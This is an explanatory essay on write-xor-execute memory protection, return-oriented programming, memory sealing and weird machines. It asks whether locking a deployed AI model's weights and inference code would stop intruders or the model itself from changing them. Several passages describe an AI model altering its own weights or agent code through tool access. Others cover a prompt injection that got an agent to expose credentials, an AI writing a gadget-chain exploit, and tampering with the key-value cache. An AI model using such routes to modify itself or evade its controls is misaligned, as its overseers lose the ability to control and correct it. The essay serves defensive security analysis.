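# Write-xor-execute memory protection, code-reuse attacks, and whether a deployed AI model's weights and inference code can be made unchangeable

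## Code, data and model weights in a computer's memory

Write-xor-execute (W^X) is an operating system rule that lets a program write to a given block of memory or run instructions from it, but never both at once. It is meant to stop attackers from inserting their own instructions into a running program and executing them. Return-oriented programming, an attack technique that researchers introduced in 2007, gets around the rule by reusing instructions already in the program. People are now discussing a similar rule for artificial intelligence, which would lock a deployed AI system so that nobody, including the system itself, could alter the model or the software that runs it. How much such a lock could secure depends on what a computer keeps in memory and which parts of it have to change while the system runs.

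### Pages and their permissions

A computer's memory is a long row of bytes, which the operating system manages in fixed-size blocks called pages, often four kilobytes each. For each running program, the operating system keeps a page table that records where each of the program's pages sits in physical memory and what the program may do with it. A program with 32-bit addresses can address four gigabytes, so with four-kilobyte pages its table needs about a million entries (Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019, *Paging*, a textbook chapter).

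An entry can carry protection bits for three permissions. Read permission lets the program copy bytes from the page, and write permission lets it replace them. Execute permission lets the processor fetch bytes from the page and treat them as instructions. On each access, the hardware looks up the page's entry and checks whether the bits allow that kind of access. If they don't, the hardware raises a fault and hands control to the operating system, which usually ends the program.

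A program can change these permissions on its own pages while it runs. The Linux manual's *mprotect(2)* page describes the call that does this and notes that it can make existing code writable. The permissions alone are therefore a weak guarantee that code will stay unchanged. A stronger guarantee requires sealing, which means fixing a page's permissions so that the running program can no longer change them.

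An instruction is a short run of bytes that makes the processor do one small thing, such as add two numbers or jump to another address. Data are the bytes that instructions work on. Both are stored in memory in the same form, and nothing in a byte marks it as an instruction. On x86 processors, the family in most desktop computers, the instruction encoding is so dense that random bytes will very probably decode as a series of valid instructions, as Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues point out in *Return-Oriented Programming*. A separate execute permission is therefore needed to mark which bytes may run as instructions.

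### Return addresses and buffer overflows

Programs consist largely of functions, routines that call one another. When a function ends, the processor must resume the function that called it where that function left off. It finds the place using the stack, a region of memory that grows and shrinks as functions start and finish. On x86, the call instruction puts the address of the caller's next instruction, known as the return address, on the stack and jumps to the called function. The return instruction at the end of that function takes the address off the stack and jumps to it. Because the stack also holds the functions' working variables, the program must be able to write to it.

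The return address is data stored in a writable page, yet it determines which instructions the processor runs next.

An attacker can exploit this with a buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program reserves for input, say 64 bytes for a user name. If the program copies the input without checking its length, an input that is too long overwrites the memory after the buffer. If the buffer is on the stack, that memory may include a return address, and the attacker can then choose which address the processor jumps to when the function ends.

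In the classic form of the attack, as Roemer and colleagues describe it, the attacker overwrites a return address to divert the program to new code that the attacker has also supplied, often in the same part of the stack. W^X stops the new code from running, because the stack has to be writable and so may not be executable, but it doesn't stop the attacker from overwriting the address. The attacker can still choose where the program goes next, but only among instructions it already contains.

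### One request to a language model

A language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are the learned numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the network turns input into output. The inference code is the software that runs the trained model, from the serving program that accepts requests to the routines on the GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic. The context is all the input the model uses to predict its next token, including instructions, documents and its own earlier output. The agent code, often called a harness, is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and stored memory.

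In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows a request through Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. The user types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md". The README is the file that introduces a software project.

The serving machine has already loaded the weights by then. *Inside vLLM* (Gordic) describes how vLLM, an open-source serving program, starts up. The program loads the weights, makes a trial run to measure how much GPU memory remains, and divides that memory into blocks for later requests. It can also compile the model and record sequences of GPU work for later replay. Some of what the GPU will run is therefore created only at start-up, so a lock on the code would have to take effect after that point. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes weights that remain in GPU memory for the life of a deployment, where the same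 copy may serve millions of requests.

The agent code now assembles the prompt, of which the user's seven-word sentence is a small part. Before that sentence, it places general instructions for the model, a list of available tools, a description of the folders the shell tool may write to, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the current directory. OpenAI's servers add a system message and put the pieces in order.

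The inference code converts the text into tokens and passes them through the network. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the central calculation. Each token enters a layer as a list of numbers, x. The code multiplies x by three matrices of weights, A, B and C, to get a query q = Ax, a key k = Bx and a value v = Cx. It then compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the results into proportions a₁, a₂, … that sum to one. The output is the weighted average a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, with one term for each token so far. The matrices are the same for every request, while the x's derive from the context, so every output depends on both the weights and the context.

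Keys and values from earlier tokens stay valid as the text grows, so the inference code saves them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. It samples one new token, appends it to the sequence, runs the network on that token and repeats. For a model with 13 billion weights, Kwon and colleagues put the size of the cache at 800 kilobytes per token, or about 1.6 gigabytes for a request of 2,048 tokens. On a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, the weights took up roughly 65 percent and the changing state of the requests close to 30 percent. Models and GPUs have grown since, but *FlashAccel* (2026) still separates the static weights, which all requests share, from the cache for each request. Serving programs also keep the cache after a request ends, in case a later prompt begins with the same text. This saves time and should not change the output. But by the formula above, anyone who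 can write false values into the cache could change the output without changing any weights.

In Bolin's example, the model's first output is a request to run a command that prints the README file. The agent code runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This loop continues until the model produces a message for the user, in this case a report that it has added the diagram. By then, a tool call has changed a file on the user's disk.

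Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a fuller record. The agent code writes events to an append-only log stored outside that code, so a new copy of the code can resume the work after a crash. A separate memory tool lets the model save parts of its context to files for later sessions.

| Item | What happens to it during the request |
|---|---|
| Weights | The inference code reads them on every pass and writes nothing back |
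| Inference code | The serving machine's processors read and execute it |
| Agent code | A processor reads and executes it; a tool call could edit its files if permissions allow |
| Context | It grows with every new token and every tool result |
| Key-value cache | The inference code writes keys and values for each new token |
| Other intermediate values | The inference code writes them and soon discards them |
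| Logs and saved memory | The agent code adds entries |
| The user's files | Tool calls read and sometimes change them |

Jain and colleagues call GPU memory a read-only store of parameters because inference never modifies them, but this is a weaker guarantee than a permission that forbids modification. W^X does not forbid it either. Weights are data that the inference code reads and the processor never executes, so a page of weights can be writable and still obey W^X as long as it is not executable. Anyone with access to that page can change the model. Locking the weights requires a stricter rule, under which their pages are readable, neither writable nor executable, and sealed.

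### What "immutable" can mean, and for whom

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) suggest locking memory so that an AI model can neither create executable pages nor write to existing ones. Extending this proposal to the weights would aim to prevent both intruders and the system itself from altering its weights or inference code after deployment.

"Immutable" can refer to three separate aims here. Let f be the function that the weights and inference code define. For a context c, f(c) is a set of probabilities for the next token.

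- The bytes do not change. The stored weights and code remain the same, bit for bit, as on the day of release.
- The computation does not change. The machine really does evaluate f, and nobody has diverted it into running something else.
- The behaviour does not change. The system goes on giving the kinds of answers, and taking the kinds of actions, that its developers saw when they tested it.

Roemer and colleagues argue that keeping malicious code out of ordinary software is not enough to keep out malicious computation, and they call the opposite assumption "flawed, but pervasive". In the slides for an earlier talk, *Return-oriented Programming* (2008), Buchanan, Roemer and colleagues state that this holds for any sufficiently large body of code without control-flow integrity, which checks that a program's jumps, calls and returns go only to destinations fixed in advance.

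A language model's behaviour can vary even when the function f that it computes stays the same. The serving machine can evaluate f correctly, from unaltered bytes, on a context c that nobody has tested. To be useful, the model must respond differently to a user who asks for a diagram and one who asks the agent to delete a folder, though the same function handles both requests. Because f yields probabilities, the same context can also lead to different tokens on different occasions.

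The lock would have to stop changes by both outside intruders and the AI system itself. An intruder starts with no access to the machine and has to gain it, perhaps through a buffer overflow or stolen credentials. The AI system starts with whatever rights its operators gave it. Producing tokens does not write to the weights, so a model can alter itself only through the agent code that carries out its tool calls. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and tools that the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. In the README example, the files are on the user's computer but the weights are on a server, so the model could reach its own weights only through a tool with access to that server. A company might well grant that access to an agent that maintains its serving software.

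An intruder can also use the AI system itself to carry out an attack. In an early design of its hosted service, Anthropic ran code written by its model Claude in the same software container as access credentials. An outsider could plant instructions in text that Claude would read, an attack known as prompt injection, and obtain the credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic fixed this by moving the credentials to where code in the container could not reach them.

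### The argument from precedent

The history of W^X suggests an argument against relying on such a lock alone, though each step of that argument could be wrong independently of the others.

1. Operating systems adopted W^X to keep attackers from running instructions of their own. While the permissions hold, it does prevent a program from executing bytes that an attacker has just written.
2. Attackers still obtained computations of their choosing from programs whose code stayed the same, byte for byte.
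3. They could do this because a running program depends on writable data, such as return addresses, to determine which instructions run and in what order. If this is the right explanation, the weakness should persist even in machines whose code nobody can rewrite at all.
4. A deployed language model depends on writable data as well. Its context, including any memory that the agent code stores for it, determines what the fixed weights produce. The comparison is loose in two respects. Overwriting a return address takes a fault in the program, while supplying context is the ordinary way to use a model. And a return address has an exact effect, while a prompt shifts probabilities.
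5. An AI system with tools can write new programs, including new agent code, in places that the lock does not cover. The locked model could stay intact while other software took over part of its work.
6. Locking the weights and inference code would therefore keep those bytes unchanged and close off the attacks that need to rewrite them. It would not by itself keep the computation or the behaviour unchanged. That would take further controls on what the locked parts read and on what the system can write elsewhere.

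## How write-xor-execute works and what it leaves open

### The rule

As a formula, W^X is a single condition on a program's memory:

for every page p, not (writable(p) and executable(p)).

Two permissions that are each on or off give four combinations, and the formula excludes one of them.

| Writable | Executable | Typical contents | Under W^X |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Constants | Allowed |
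| No | Yes | The program's code | Allowed |
| Yes | No | The stack, variables, input | Allowed |
| Yes | Yes | Code that the program writes as it runs | Forbidden |

The name is slightly inaccurate, because a strict "exclusive or" would require each page to have exactly one of the two permissions, and operating systems also allow pages with neither (the first row). *Kernel W^X Improvements In OpenBSD* (Larkin, 2015) describes how OpenBSD, a free Unix-like operating system, set permissions for the memory of its kernel, the core of the system. Code got read and execute permission, constants got only read permission, and other data got read and write permission.

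### Enforcement, with an example

The operating system sets the permissions for each page of memory, and the processor enforces them. In OpenBSD, a program's request for memory passes through two layers of the kernel. The first is the same on every type of processor and rejects requests for pages that are both writable and executable. The second writes the permissions into the page table in the format the processor uses. On 64-bit x86 processors, a page table entry is 64 bits long, and its top bit means "no execute". If that bit is 1, the processor raises a fault instead of fetching an instruction from the page.

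The 64-byte user-name buffer from the earlier example could be in a program running on Windows XP with Service Pack 2, the 2004 update that introduced Microsoft's version of the protection. *Memory Protection Technologies* (Andersen and Abella, 2004) describes how Windows responds when injected code tries to run.

1. Windows gives the stack's pages read and write permission and sets their no-execute bits.
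2. An attacker sends a name that is far too long. It contains machine instructions and a false return address that points to them. The program copies all of it onto the stack. The page is writable, so the processor allows every one of these writes.
3. The function ends. Its return instruction reads the false address from the stack, which read permission allows.
4. The processor tries to fetch an instruction from that address. It finds the no-execute bit set and raises an exception before any injected byte has run.
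5. Windows reports an access violation, with the code 8 to mark it as an attempt to execute. Most programs have no routine for handling this, so Windows ends the process.

On earlier versions of Windows, the fourth step would have succeeded. Microsoft's *Understanding DEP as a mitigation technology part 1* (2009) explains that code could run from a page even if the programmer had asked for only read and write permission. With the protection on, the attacker still crashes the program. Andersen and Abella accept this because malicious code could easily do more harm than a terminated process.

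Had the false address pointed to the program's own code, the processor would have found execute permission there and carried on.

### How operating systems came to adopt it

The idea is much older than the name. The Burroughs 5000, a computer introduced in 1961, accessed all code and data through tagged descriptors. It could not change code through a code descriptor or execute data through a data descriptor.

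Forty years later, ordinary PCs had no equivalent for individual pages. The x86 page table had no execute bit, so a program could run code from any page it could read. The processors could restrict execution over larger segments of memory, but nearly all operating systems used a single flat address space, which made that feature useless.

PaX, a set of security patches for the Linux kernel, supplied the missing permission through software in October 2000. *announcing PaX* (Griffiths, 2000) quotes the project calling this "a non-trivial task", since the processor's page table did not provide for it. OpenBSD's developers introduced the name W^X in 2003. Their version 3.3, released that May, applied the rule on four processor families that had an execute bit for each page, and version 3.4 extended it to ordinary PCs in November, according to the timeline in isopenbsdsecu.re's *W^X*. PaX supporters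 complained that OpenBSD had not acknowledged the earlier work. OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, replied in an August 2003 message, *Buffer overflow prevention*, that his project had developed W^X without knowing of PaX, and he called the likeness "convergent evolution".

Hardware then made the protection much easier to provide. AMD included a no-execute bit in its 64-bit x86 design, and Intel added the same feature, called Execute Disable, to later Pentium 4 processors. Microsoft used both in Data Execution Prevention (DEP), which shipped with Windows XP Service Pack 2 in August 2004. By default, DEP covered only Windows' own system programs and applications that opted in, because Microsoft expected it to break some existing software. Microsoft's *Data Execution Prevention* cautions developers that DEP is not a comprehensive defence.

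Kernels took longer to adopt write-xor-execute. Data pages in OpenBSD's own kernel were readable, writable and executable until Larkin and colleagues changed the permissions in 2014 and 2015. The work took months, but on 64-bit PCs they found no OpenBSD code that had needed all three permissions at once.

### A program that changes its own permissions

W^X restricts a page's permissions at any one moment, but those permissions can change. A program can write instructions to a writable page, remove write permission and then request execute permission. It can then run code that did not exist when it started, without violating W^X, because the page was never writable and executable at the same time. On Linux, the mprotect call described in the Linux manual is enough to make these permission changes.

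Adding time to the formula makes the gap visible. The plain rule is:

for every page p and time t, not (writable(p, t) and executable(p, t)).

A rule that kept out new code would have to cover different times as well:

for every page p and any times s and t, not (writable(p, s) and executable(p, t)).

Under the second rule, a page that has ever been writable can never become executable, and a page that has ever been executable can never become writable. The difference matters because an attacker who controls a return address may be able to make the program call the function that changes a page's permissions. *Mandatory W^X in userland*, published on isopenbsdsecu.re, a site critical of OpenBSD's defences, treats this as the main weakness of the plain rule.

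PaX adopted something close to the second rule in November 2000, with a feature called MPROTECT. The kernel tracks memory in mappings, which are runs of pages that the program obtained together. It records whether each mapping is writable or executable now and whether it may become writable or executable later, which gives sixteen possible states. The PaX documentation identifies the states in which nobody can introduce new code, and four of these remain after excluding the ones that Linux already ruled out. Two are for mappings that can be written to but never executed, and two are for mappings that can be executed but never written to. The kernel puts each new mapping in one of these two groups and keeps it there, except for some older shared libraries that the system has to adjust as it loads them.

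The only way left to bring in new code is to load it from a file. An attacker would first have to create or alter a file on the machine, and PaX relies on other access controls to prevent that.

OpenBSD was more permissive at first. De Raadt (2003) explained in *Buffer overflow prevention* that W^X was the system's default behaviour "until some process asks for something that has both write and execute permission". Thirteen years later, OpenBSD 6.0 stopped allowing most programs this exception. A program could now break the rule only if its file was specially marked and stored on a part of the disk where the administrator permitted violations. But the rule still only prevented a page from being writable and executable at the same time, so a program could write to a page and make it executable afterwards.

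Microsoft (2017) introduced Arbitrary Code Guard in Windows to protect its Edge browser. Edge ran web pages in separate content processes, and the kernel stopped these processes from making existing code pages writable or creating new pages of unsigned code. A companion feature let content processes load library files only if the files had an accepted digital signature. Microsoft had also barred content processes from starting other processes, because an attacker could otherwise have started one with weaker restrictions.

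Microsoft acknowledged that attackers could still use the signed code in ways its developers never intended, and that the feature was not designed to stop privileged software elsewhere on the machine from injecting code into the browser. The second limit matters for a lock on an AI system because restricting what a process may do to its own memory does not stop an administrator, or an intruder with administrator rights, from changing that memory.

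### Sealing

PaX and Arbitrary Code Guard restrict which permission changes a program may make. Sealing prevents any further permission changes on the pages it covers. OpenBSD has provided sealing since version 7.3 through a call named mimmutable, according to OpenBSD's *mimmutable(2)* (2024).

De Raadt (2022) explains in *More on mimmutable* that almost no program needs to call mimmutable itself. The kernel seals most of a program's memory when it loads the program. The loader, which connects the program to its shared libraries, has to make some changes before it seals the remaining parts. After that, the program cannot undo the seal. In the memory layout de Raadt gives for *cat*, a small program that prints files, everything is sealed except one four-kilobyte page, leaving aside memory the program requested while running. The memory allocator deliberately switches that page between read-only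 and writable.

Linux gained a similar call, mseal, in version 6.10. Corbet (2024), in *Memory sealing for the GNU C Library*, reports that its first purpose was to protect the Chrome browser. The call prevents a program from changing a sealed page's permissions, removing the page or replacing it. If it blocked only permission changes, an attacker could replace the whole page instead. No call exists to unseal memory, so a seal lasts as long as the process. Corbet also describes a proposal for the GNU C Library (glibc), which most Linux programs depend on, to seal program code automatically. In 2026, glibc 2.43 added a function that lets programs request sealing.

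Despite the name of OpenBSD's call, sealing does not make the contents of memory immutable. In *Introduction of mseal*, Xu states this explicitly for Linux, where debugging interfaces and a few other mechanisms can write even to read-only memory. This is partly by design, and an operator who wants to prevent such writes needs separate controls.

A program also cannot release sealed memory before it exits, so sealing is a poor fit for memory that a program uses briefly and then releases. It would suit long-lived model weights better, at least when they are in a computer's main memory, but replacing the model would then mean starting a new process.

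### Just-in-time compilers

Some programs have to write code and run it. A web browser receives JavaScript as text, and a just-in-time (JIT) compiler turns the parts that run often into machine instructions while the page is open. This makes web pages much faster, but W^X is designed to prevent it, because the processor cannot distinguish the compiler's instructions from an attacker's.

The simplest way to accommodate a program that cannot run under write-xor-execute is to exempt it. When OpenBSD was tightening its rule, Weisgerber, one of its developers, warned colleagues that "everything Mozilla" would stop running without the right marks. PaX also allows exemptions for individual programs, but according to its documentation, it cannot guarantee which attacks will fail against an application that needs to generate code as it runs.

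Browser developers have tried to avoid a full exemption. Starting in 2016, Firefox's compiler made its pages writable while it worked on them and executable afterwards. This satisfies the plain rule but not the stricter one, and Firefox dropped the practice on some platforms in 2023 because it slowed the browser down. Another method gives the same physical memory two addresses, one writable and the other executable. Each page then follows the plain rule, although the underlying memory is both writable and executable.

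Microsoft moved Edge's compiler into a separate process, which wrote the machine code and placed it in the content process. The content process could run the code but not alter it. This was safer only as long as an attacker could not interfere with the handover. In 2018 Ivan Fratric of Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, published details of a weakness in how the compiler and Arbitrary Code Guard worked together (The Register, *Wanna break Microsoft's Edge browser?*, 2018). Fratric also thought Microsoft's fix might be inadequate.

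An AI serving program that compiles its model at start-up needs a similar exception, but possibly for less time. A browser can receive new JavaScript for as long as it is open, whereas a serving program may finish compiling before it accepts any requests.

### Writable data

All these measures restrict what can become code, but none requires data to stay the same. In PaX's scheme, one of the good states is a mapping that is writable and can never become executable. In de Raadt's listing for *cat*, the eight-megabyte stack is sealed with read and write permission. OpenBSD at first let programs change a sealed page from writable to read-only, but de Raadt (2024) announced the removal of that option in a message about mseal's documentation. Sealing a writable page now guarantees that it will remain writable.

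Developers can make some data read-only. By 2003, OpenBSD kept certain tables of function addresses read-only except while the loader updated them. Weights could be protected the same way, but the stack could not, and neither could a language model's context or key-value cache.

A PaX planning document from March 2003 assumed an attacker who could read and write a program's memory at will, and listed three things the attacker might do: run new code, run existing code out of its proper order, or run existing code in its proper order on altered data. Page permissions dealt with the first, except for code loaded from files. The developers hoped to make progress on the second. They suspected that a general defence against the third was as hard as the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve.

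When an attacker overwrites a return address, every page in the program still complies with W^X.

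## How return-oriented programming builds new behaviour from unchanged code

### Return-into-libc

Once W^X rules out new instructions, an attacker can most simply use an overwritten return address to send the program to a complete function it already contains. On Unix-like systems the usual target is libc, the standard C library, which nearly every program loads. Its functions can open files, start other programs and make other requests to the operating system. On 32-bit x86 processors functions normally take their arguments from the stack, so an attacker who controls the stack can choose both the function and its arguments. Security researchers call this method return-into-libc.

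Solar Designer, a pseudonymous security researcher, published the first working example, which defeated Solar Designer's own Linux patch for making the stack non-executable. In June 1997, Solar Designer (1997) conceded in *Non-executable stack patch* that attackers could get around the patch and that return-into-libc was probably the best way to do it, although they would need to know the exact version of libc on the machine. Two months later, *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* presented an exploit and a countermeasure, and credited an earlier discussion on the Linux kernel mailing list. In February 1998, Solar Designer wrote that attackers could bypass the patch, that it was still worth using, and that its users should still fix known buffer overflows.

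Others soon learned to call several functions in a row. McDonald did it on SPARC processors in 1999, and Newsham and then Nergal did it on x86 over the next two years. Even so, operating systems later adopted W^X. In *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, Shacham (2007) gives two reasons why people thought return-into-libc was much weaker than code injection. It seemed to allow only straight-line programs, which call one function after another and cannot loop or branch. It also depended on which functions were available, so libc's maintainers might be able to weaken attackers by removing the most useful ones.

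Shacham showed that both beliefs were mistaken, using a technique that calls no functions at all.

### The stack as a program

Return-oriented programming combines gadgets, which are short runs of existing instructions that each end in a return. Many are only two or three instructions long. Each gadget does very little by itself, so the attacker connects them to produce new behaviour.

Return-oriented programming relies on two registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. The instruction pointer holds the address of the next instruction to run, and the stack pointer holds the address of the top of the stack. A return instruction copies the entry at the top of the stack into the instruction pointer, then moves the stack pointer to the next entry.

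At the end of an ordinary function, a return instruction makes the processor read an address from the stack and jump to it. If the instructions at that address also end in a return, the processor reads the next address on the stack and jumps again. An attacker who fills the stack with the addresses of such instruction sequences, called gadgets, can therefore make the processor run them in the order listed. Roemer and colleagues describe this as a program in which the stack pointer has taken the place of the instruction pointer.

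The list can contain numbers as well as addresses. Compilers often use an instruction that takes the top entry off the stack and puts it in a register. A gadget made of that instruction followed by a return loads the value the attacker placed next in the list.

### A toy example

Suppose a program contains three code fragments scattered across unrelated functions. Each fragment works on the same register, R, and ends in a return instruction.

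- LOAD takes the next entry off the stack and puts it in R.
- ADD takes the next entry off the stack and adds it to R.
- STORE takes the next entry off the stack, treats it as a location in memory, and copies R to that location.

An attacker wants the program to add 2 and 3 and leave the answer in a location named *total*. No function in the program does this. Using a buffer overflow, the attacker writes six entries onto the stack, with the first one replacing a return address:

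LOAD, 2, ADD, 3, STORE, *total*

The names stand for addresses. When the current function ends, its return instruction reads the first entry and jumps to LOAD.

| Entries read | What the processor does | R afterwards | *total* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOAD, 2 | Puts 2 in R, then returns | 2 | Unchanged |
| ADD, 3 | Adds 3 to R, then returns | 5 | Unchanged |
| STORE, *total* | Copies R to *total*, then returns | 5 | 5 |

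The attacker has written no instructions. The three fragments are in pages that are executable and not writable, while the list and *total* are in pages that are writable and not executable. The processor reads the list as data and never fetches an instruction from it. The attack therefore complies with W^X and even with a stricter rule like PaX's.

A different list gives a different program. LOAD, 2, ADD, 3, ADD, 3, STORE, *total* leaves 8 in *total*, using the same three fragments.

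These lists are still straight-line programs. To make a loop or a decision, the attacker needs gadgets that change the stack pointer itself. Moving it back to an earlier entry repeats part of the list, and moving it forward skips part. Let s be the stack pointer's position in the list, k a number of entries and b the result of some test, either 0 or 1. A group of gadgets that performs

s ← s + k·b

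carries on with the next entry if b is 0 and skips k entries if b is 1, which is a conditional branch. Roemer and colleagues say that this is generally the hardest part of bringing the technique to a new processor. Processors have plenty of branch instructions, but those change the instruction pointer, so they are no use for moving around the list.

A set of gadgets is Turing-complete if it can load constants, read and write memory, do arithmetic and logic, and branch on the results. With enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation a computer can. Shacham assembled such a set from a single version of libc on Linux, along with gadgets for making requests to the operating system. In 2011 other researchers built a Turing-complete system from calls to whole libc functions, which showed that this older method was also more powerful than had been thought.

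Roemer and colleagues also wrote a small programming language for SPARC attacks and a compiler that translated it into stack data. Their first attack, which counted down and then opened a command shell, took more than 12 hours to build by hand and about 15 minutes with the compiler. Another attack made a vulnerable program generate ten random numbers and sort them using nested loops. It used just over 24 kilobytes of stack data and 381 short sequences of existing instructions.

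AI models can now write such chains. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had autonomously produced a working attack on the network file server of FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. The attack used a chain of 20 gadgets.

### Where the gadgets come from

On x86, many gadgets are instructions that no programmer or compiler intended, because x86 instructions vary in length and may start at any byte. Shacham compares x86 code to English printed without spaces or punctuation, where a reader can find words the writer didn't intend. "Address" contains "dress", and "the address" contains "head". A processor that starts one byte late may likewise decode different instructions. In one libc function, Shacham found two instructions that became four when read from the second byte, and the last of the four was a return.

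To find such sequences, Shacham's search program located every byte in the library that could act as a return and worked backwards from it, testing whether the preceding bytes formed valid instructions. It found thousands of sequences. Although real attackers have no reason to exclude sequences that the compiler had put there on purpose, the search tried to do so, which meant that the attack would still work if the compiler generated different code or functions were removed.

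In 2007, Shacham claimed, for x86 only, that any sufficiently large body of code would contain enough useful instruction sequences for arbitrary computation. Processors such as MIPS have no unintended instructions to find, because every instruction has the same length and starts at a fixed interval. It was therefore reasonable to suspect that the problem arose entirely because x86 instructions vary in length and can start at any byte.

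SPARC, a processor family from Sun Microsystems, was a good test of that suspicion. Its instructions are all four bytes long, and the hardware does not allow execution to start in the middle of one. It also first keeps return addresses in registers rather than on the stack. Buchanan, Roemer, Shacham and Savage nevertheless got the technique to work there in 2008. The last few instructions before a function's return can be useful outside their original setting, and the C library of Sun's Solaris operating system, about 1.3 megabytes in size, contained more than 4,000 such endings. Because the supply of registers is limited, the processor starts copying the older ones to the stack after about eight nested function calls. These include the return addresses, which an overflow can then overwrite.

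The researchers generalised from these two very different processors, conjecturing that any sufficiently large body of executable code will contain the necessary sequences, whatever the processor or operating system. They did not prove this or say how much code is enough.

Later evidence has supported them. By 2010 other researchers had extended the technique to four more processor families, including the ARM chips used in phones. In *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns*, Checkoway, Davi and colleagues built Turing-complete sets on x86 and ARM without return instructions, using other instruction sequences that have the same effect.

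*PIMROP* (Tegge, Fang and Jones, November 2026) tested a much less familiar machine, a commercial UPMEM product that places small processors on memory chips so that they can work on data without moving it to the main processor. Its instructions have a fixed length, as on SPARC. The standard runtime library contained 517 usable gadgets, covering all five kinds of operation needed for arbitrary computation. The library has 6,711 instructions and the processor has room for at most 4,096, so no program could hold all of these gadgets. But a single test program held enough of them for the researchers to extract a secret in all ten runs, using only reused fragments.

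Tegge and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulator, against a program they had deliberately made vulnerable. The processor has no W^X protection, so they assumed that the attacker could not inject code. The result is better evidence of how common gadgets are than of how easily someone could attack a real installation. They also cite earlier demonstrations by others of code reuse on GPUs.

### The assumption that failed

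Roemer and colleagues use return-oriented programming to show that an attacker can make a program carry out malicious computation without introducing malicious code. During the attack on the toy program, every instruction remains identical to the original.

Roemer and colleagues list other defences that rely on the same assumption as W^X: code signing, most virus scanning, and attestation, in which hardware produces a signed report of the software loaded on a machine. All of these work by distinguishing good code from bad, but a return-oriented attack uses only good code. An attestation report on an AI server could accurately list the approved inference code while an attacker was using that code for something else.

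### The attacker needs a way in

Gadgets are harmless unless an attacker can run them in a new order. According to Roemer and colleagues, an attacker must first divert the program from its normal course and then make it do something useful to the attacker. Return-oriented programming is a method for the second task only, so the attacker must find the flaw that allows the diversion by other means.

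That flaw may be a buffer overflow on the stack, but it could also be one that lets an attacker overwrite a function's address stored elsewhere in memory and use it to point the stack pointer at a list prepared in advance. If a program checks the length of every input and has no other weakness of this kind, an attacker cannot use its gadgets, however many it has.

The UPMEM study shows that programs can meet one of the two requirements without the other. Tegge and colleagues found gadgets in all 13 of the benchmark programs they scanned. They also examined the 48 places where a set of 16 such programs copied data in the way their attack exploits, and none had the flaw. In 42 of these the length was fixed in advance, and in the other six the program limited it before copying. The researchers worry that this depends on programmers getting every case right, because nothing else on the processor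 would catch a mistake.

Code reuse is also possible in memory-safe languages, which are designed to prevent errors such as buffer overflows. *Memory Safety Isn't All You Need* (2026) gives a formal definition for that setting, under which a vulnerable program must have both a weakness and a gadget. Having both may not be enough, because the weakness may not let the attacker influence the data the gadget uses.

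For an AI system, this means the quality of the inference code matters as much as whether anyone can rewrite it. Making that code unchangeable would also preserve its flaws, so developers would still have to find them before release or keep an authorised way to repair them afterwards.

### When an attacker needs full computation by reuse

Most attackers have never needed a Turing-complete set of gadgets. McDonald showed in 1999 that a short first stage built from existing code could call the function that changes a page's permissions and then run new machine code, which gives the attacker all the power of code injection.

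Roemer and colleagues write that on ordinary platforms, Turing completeness without code injection "is irrelevant as a practical matter", and they credit Solar Designer, McDonald and other earlier researchers with the practical attacks. They see practical value in their own contribution only where nobody can change the memory protections, such as on the iPhone and the AVC Advantage, a voting machine.

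*Systematic Analysis of Defenses Against Return-Oriented Programming* (Skowyra, Casteel and colleagues, 2013) reports that real attacks often used code reuse only to switch off W^X, sometimes by calling a single function, and then ran an injected program.

Full computation by reuse would matter if inference code were locked. Sealed pages, or a rule like PaX's that permanently separates writable from executable memory, would block McDonald's shortcut, so an intruder would have to do everything with the code already present. Writing a long chain of gadgets is far harder than writing ordinary machine code, but gadget compilers, and now AI models, have reduced the work.

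Turing completeness means there is no general limit on what reused code can compute, but an intruder may not need that much, because many harmful actions require only a few steps in the right order. Skowyra and colleagues asked whether attackers could still install practical malware if W^X worked perfectly and nobody could turn it off. They counted an attack as successful if it could deliver at least one of five common types of malicious program, such as a downloader or a backdoor. They built examples showing that code reuse alone was enough, even in linear sequences with no loops or branches.

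### Weird machines

Return addresses are one of many kinds of writable data that influence what existing code does. Another is the data kept by a memory allocator, the library code that hands out blocks of memory and takes them back. Some allocators keep a list of free blocks and store its links beside the blocks. If an attacker uses an overflow to change those links, the allocator's normal housekeeping may write a value the attacker chose to a location the attacker chose. In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) call such an effect a "weird instruction". A collection of these instructions makes up a "weird machine" inside the target, which the attacker programs by sending crafted input.

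Bratus and colleagues compare a working exploit to a constructive proof in mathematics. The exploit shows that a system can perform a computation its designers thought impossible, by making the system perform it.

Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, gives the idea a formal definition. It starts from an intended machine, which is the program the developer meant to write, described as a set of states and rules for moving between them. The actual program imitates this machine on a real computer, which has many more possible states. Dullien divides the computer's states into three groups that do not overlap:

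all states = sane states ∪ transitory states ∪ weird states

A sane state represents a state of the intended machine. A transitory state occurs while the program moves between sane states. All other states are weird, meaning they correspond to nothing in the developer's design. A program can enter a weird state through a programming error, a hardware fault, or damage to the program in storage or transmission.

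The program may keep running when this happens, applying rules that were written for sane states. The attacker's inputs determine which rules it applies and in what order, so they act as instructions for a machine that nobody designed. Dullien defines exploitation as getting a program into a weird state and then supplying inputs that make it violate one of its security properties. In return-oriented programming, the overflow produces the weird state, and the list on the stack is the attacker's program.

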